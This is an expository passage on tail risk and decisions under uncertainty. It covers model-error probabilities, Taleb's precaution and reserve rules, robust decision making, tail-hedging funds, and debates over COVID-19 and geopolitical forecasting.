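Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the model is wrong and the disaster happens is then one in a million. The case where the model is right adds just under one in a billion, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the model's estimate. Refining the model until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change that total. The correction matters much less for ordinary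 risks. With the same two numbers, an estimate of 10% would only change to 9.99%.

Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but the rate might be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors with roughly 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on getting the dose right. For a predictive model, developers could count how often similar models failed in new places. The record in medicine suggests a rate far above 1 in 1,000.

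The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on a calculation with about 30 steps, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation had a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

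This is why the last number, the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest to find. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is unreliable than for replacing it. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger.

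A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it does not share the first one's assumptions. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both fail one time in a million. If they share a premise that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, both fail about 100 times as often.

### Taleb's rules

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb recommends changing what one stands to lose, since nobody can estimate the probabilities well. One way is to cap the loss, whatever causes it. The investor who borrowed $29 for every dollar of his own lost more than all his own money when prices fell by 4%. If he had borrowed only one dollar for each of his own, he would have lost 8% of his money in the same fall, and he could have set that borrowing limit without any model of share prices.

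Taleb also advises keeping reserves, even when doing so reduces efficiency. Suppose two lenders each make a profit of $1 a year on $100 of loans. One has $3 of its own money behind the loans and earns 33% a year on it, while the other has $10 and earns 10%. The first looks better run in every ordinary year, but a 4% loss on the loans would ruin it. Annual bonuses make this worse, because the first lender's managers may collect them for years before such a loss occurs.

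Taleb distrusts stress tests based on past crises because the worst past losses in his data did not predict later ones. But anyone who stops using them still has to decide how large a reserve to keep, and Taleb's rules do not give a figure. A reverse stress test offers some help. Managers assume the firm has failed, work back to the size of loss that would cause the failure, and then decide whether they can accept that limit.

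Financial regulators face the same difficulty. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, argue that nobody can prevent new black swans, so policies should build resilience to crises nobody can foresee. Das (2025), in *How ‘resilience’ became global finance’s mirage of strength*, objects that resilience has become a guiding principle without a practical meaning. A minimum level of capital would give resilience a practical meaning, but regulators would still have to choose the level.

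### Plans that work under several models

Robust decision methods can help with that choice. An analyst looks for a plan that gives acceptable results under many models instead of relying on the most likely one. The town with 50 recorded floods could hardly tell which of three tails was right. Suppose it can build a levee of 5, 7 or 9 metres for $100 million, $250 million or $450 million, and each flood that overtops the levee does $1 billion of damage. The table shows the building cost plus the expected damage over 100 years.

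| Levee | Tail with an upper limit | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | $110 million | $1,020 million | $1,890 million |
| 7 metres | $250 million | $270 million | $600 million |
| 9 metres | $450 million | $450 million | $570 million |

The best levee differs from model to model. But the 7-metre levee costs at most $140 million more than the best choice under any of them, compared with $340 million for the 9-metre levee and over $1.3 billion for the 5-metre one. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose maximum extra cost is smallest. A town that considered only the worst case would choose the 9-metre levee, which costs $30 million less than the 7-metre one under the power law but at least $180 million more under the other two models.

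In the early 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a broader version called robust decision making. Analysts run each plan through many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise the plan. For example, the town might build wider foundations so that it could raise the levee later. The method covers only the futures someone thought to simulate, and none of the three models here includes a dam failure upstream.

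### Handing over and stopping

A system can also handle familiar cases itself and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. If a review costs $20 and a mistake costs $10,000, a reviewer who is always right is worth paying whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2%. This approach relies on a shift detector to notice the unfamiliar cases, but a case that leads to disaster may look like all the earlier ones.

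Unfamiliar cases also tend to arrive together. A hospital network that sends the unfamiliar 1% of its 10,000 daily scans to specialists gives them 100 to read. If a new scanner makes 60% of the scans look unfamiliar, the specialists have 6,000 to read.

Stopping helps only if it is safe to stop. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Stopping can even add to the danger. In January 2016 China began closing its share markets for the day whenever prices fell 7%. The rule closed them twice in the first four trading days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. The authorities then suspended it.

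### What protection costs

Protection against a market crash costs money in most years. Suppose it costs 2% of a portfolio each year and pays 30% in a crash. It breaks even on average if a crash happens once every 15 years. Even at that rate, an investor has a 50% chance of going ten years without a crash and paying about 20% of the portfolio with no payout.

Universa Investments, a fund that Taleb advises, gained over 100% during the 2008 crisis and made more than $1 billion in one week of August 2015. Press reports put its return in March 2020 at over 3,600%. That figure can't apply to all the money a client sets aside for protection. According to the fund, a portfolio with 3.3% in Universa and the rest in large American shares would have roughly broken even that month, when the shares alone fell about 12%. A 3,600% return on the whole 3.3% would have more than doubled the portfolio.

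These are results from the fund's best periods. Taleb's earlier fund, Empirica, closed in 2004 after several years of weak returns. Roni Israelov, then at the investment firm AQR, found in 2017 that regularly buying options that pay out when American shares fall typically protected investors less well than holding fewer shares. AQR sells competing strategies, but the comparison is fair because holding fewer shares also limits losses. But CalPERS, California's public pension fund, ended its tail protection shortly before the 2020 crash, partly because of the cost, and reportedly missed a gain of more than $1 billion.

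Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended forecasting tournaments in *False Dichotomy Alert* and challenged Taleb to be open about his strategies' performance. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that qualified investors could already see the returns, and that one track record cannot support a general claim. They are right about the track record, but that also makes Universa's success weak evidence that tail protection works in general.

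### When precaution points both ways

For the worst risks, Taleb favours precaution even when it requires large sacrifices. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* reserves this for harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Small risks of ruin add up, so someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. The paper treats the harm from ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it.

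This reasoning fails when both choices carry a risk of ruin. The paper recommends severe limits on genetically modified crops, on the grounds that their possible harm is global. But suppose a new disease attacked a staple crop and only a modified variety could resist it. The limits could then contribute to a global famine. When both possible losses are infinite, the calculation cannot rank the choices, and someone has to judge which disaster is more likely.

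In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that a strong precautionary rule forbids inaction as well as action, because every choice creates some risk. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein still accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster can make sense. The difficulty is deciding which disasters to insure against.

### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

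Governments faced this difficulty in 2020. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) used records from the past 2,500 years to argue that pandemic deaths have an extremely fat tail. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) put the tail exponent below 1, which means that sample averages never converge. It concluded that single-number forecasts of deaths were unscientific, and that governments should act early rather than wait for better data.

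Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that the forecasts had failed. One model had predicted over 23,000 deaths in the US state of Georgia within a month of reopening, but there were 896. They accepted drastic measures at the start, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but wanted governments to reconsider as data arrived. Taleb had compared precaution to buying fire insurance, and they replied that a long lockdown could be like insurance that costs more than the house. They said planners who considered extreme forecasts of COVID-19 deaths should also consider extreme forecasts of the harm from lockdowns, which by one estimate might include 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

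They also objected that Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics were the most noticed in history, so the sample was biased towards extremes. Taleb and colleagues answered that the study covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 gave similar tail exponents. The first answer deals with small outbreaks, which provide little information about the extreme tail. The second is weaker because every subset came from the same 72 epidemics, so the comparison could not detect large epidemics that nobody had recorded.

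The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both favoured masks and avoiding large gatherings, and Taleb and colleagues described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers early. When Ioannidis and colleagues wrote, the recorded death toll was about 450,000. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That estimate supports the warning that the toll could become far larger, but it does not settle whether long lockdowns did more good than harm.

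Giving ranges instead of single numbers did not make COVID-19 forecasts reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts and found that, while cases were growing in three major waves, ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case models did worse than assuming no change. Death forecasts did better against a similar baseline, probably because deaths follow cases by several weeks.

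### Yes-or-no questions and the size of a loss

Taleb has a related dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Entrants gave probabilities for questions such as whether the Assad government in Syria would collapse in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

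Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that skill at answering yes-or-no questions does not necessarily lead to good decisions. One example is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so the bet makes sense.

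Fat tails make the difference larger. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 10% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. Under a power law, the expected number of deaths from such a war is

10% × 1 million × α/(α − 1),

or 150,000 if α is 3 and about 770,000 if α is 1.15. Taleb and colleagues go further and say that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected loss. That is too strong, because doubling the probability in this formula doubles the expected deaths if α stays the same. They are right that the two can move in opposite directions, for example if wars become rarer but deadlier.

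Taleb makes the same criticism of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Nobody can use these contracts to insure fully against a collapse without knowing how large it will be. A market could offer separate contracts for more than one, two and four million deaths, which would describe much of the tail, but matching it exactly would take infinitely many. When Taleb dismissed these markets in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, one of their leading advocates, commented on Econlib that the claim had no theoretical or empirical support. Taleb later set out the theory behind his claim in a 2019 paper.

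Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments never aimed to measure the size of disasters, and that most of the questions concerned events with probabilities between 10% and 90%. They expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and say nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argue that precaution also depends on probabilities, even unstated ones, because no government can prepare for every imaginable threat. They ask what a US president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision.

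Whether to prepare for an event depends on its probability, the cost of preparing and the damage that preparing would prevent. If preparations cost $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, they are worth buying when the chance of the event is above 5%. A rise from 1% to 10% would change the decision, but a rise from 15% to 17% would not. If the tail is fatter than planners think and the average damage prevented is $600 billion, the preparations would be worth buying even at 1%.
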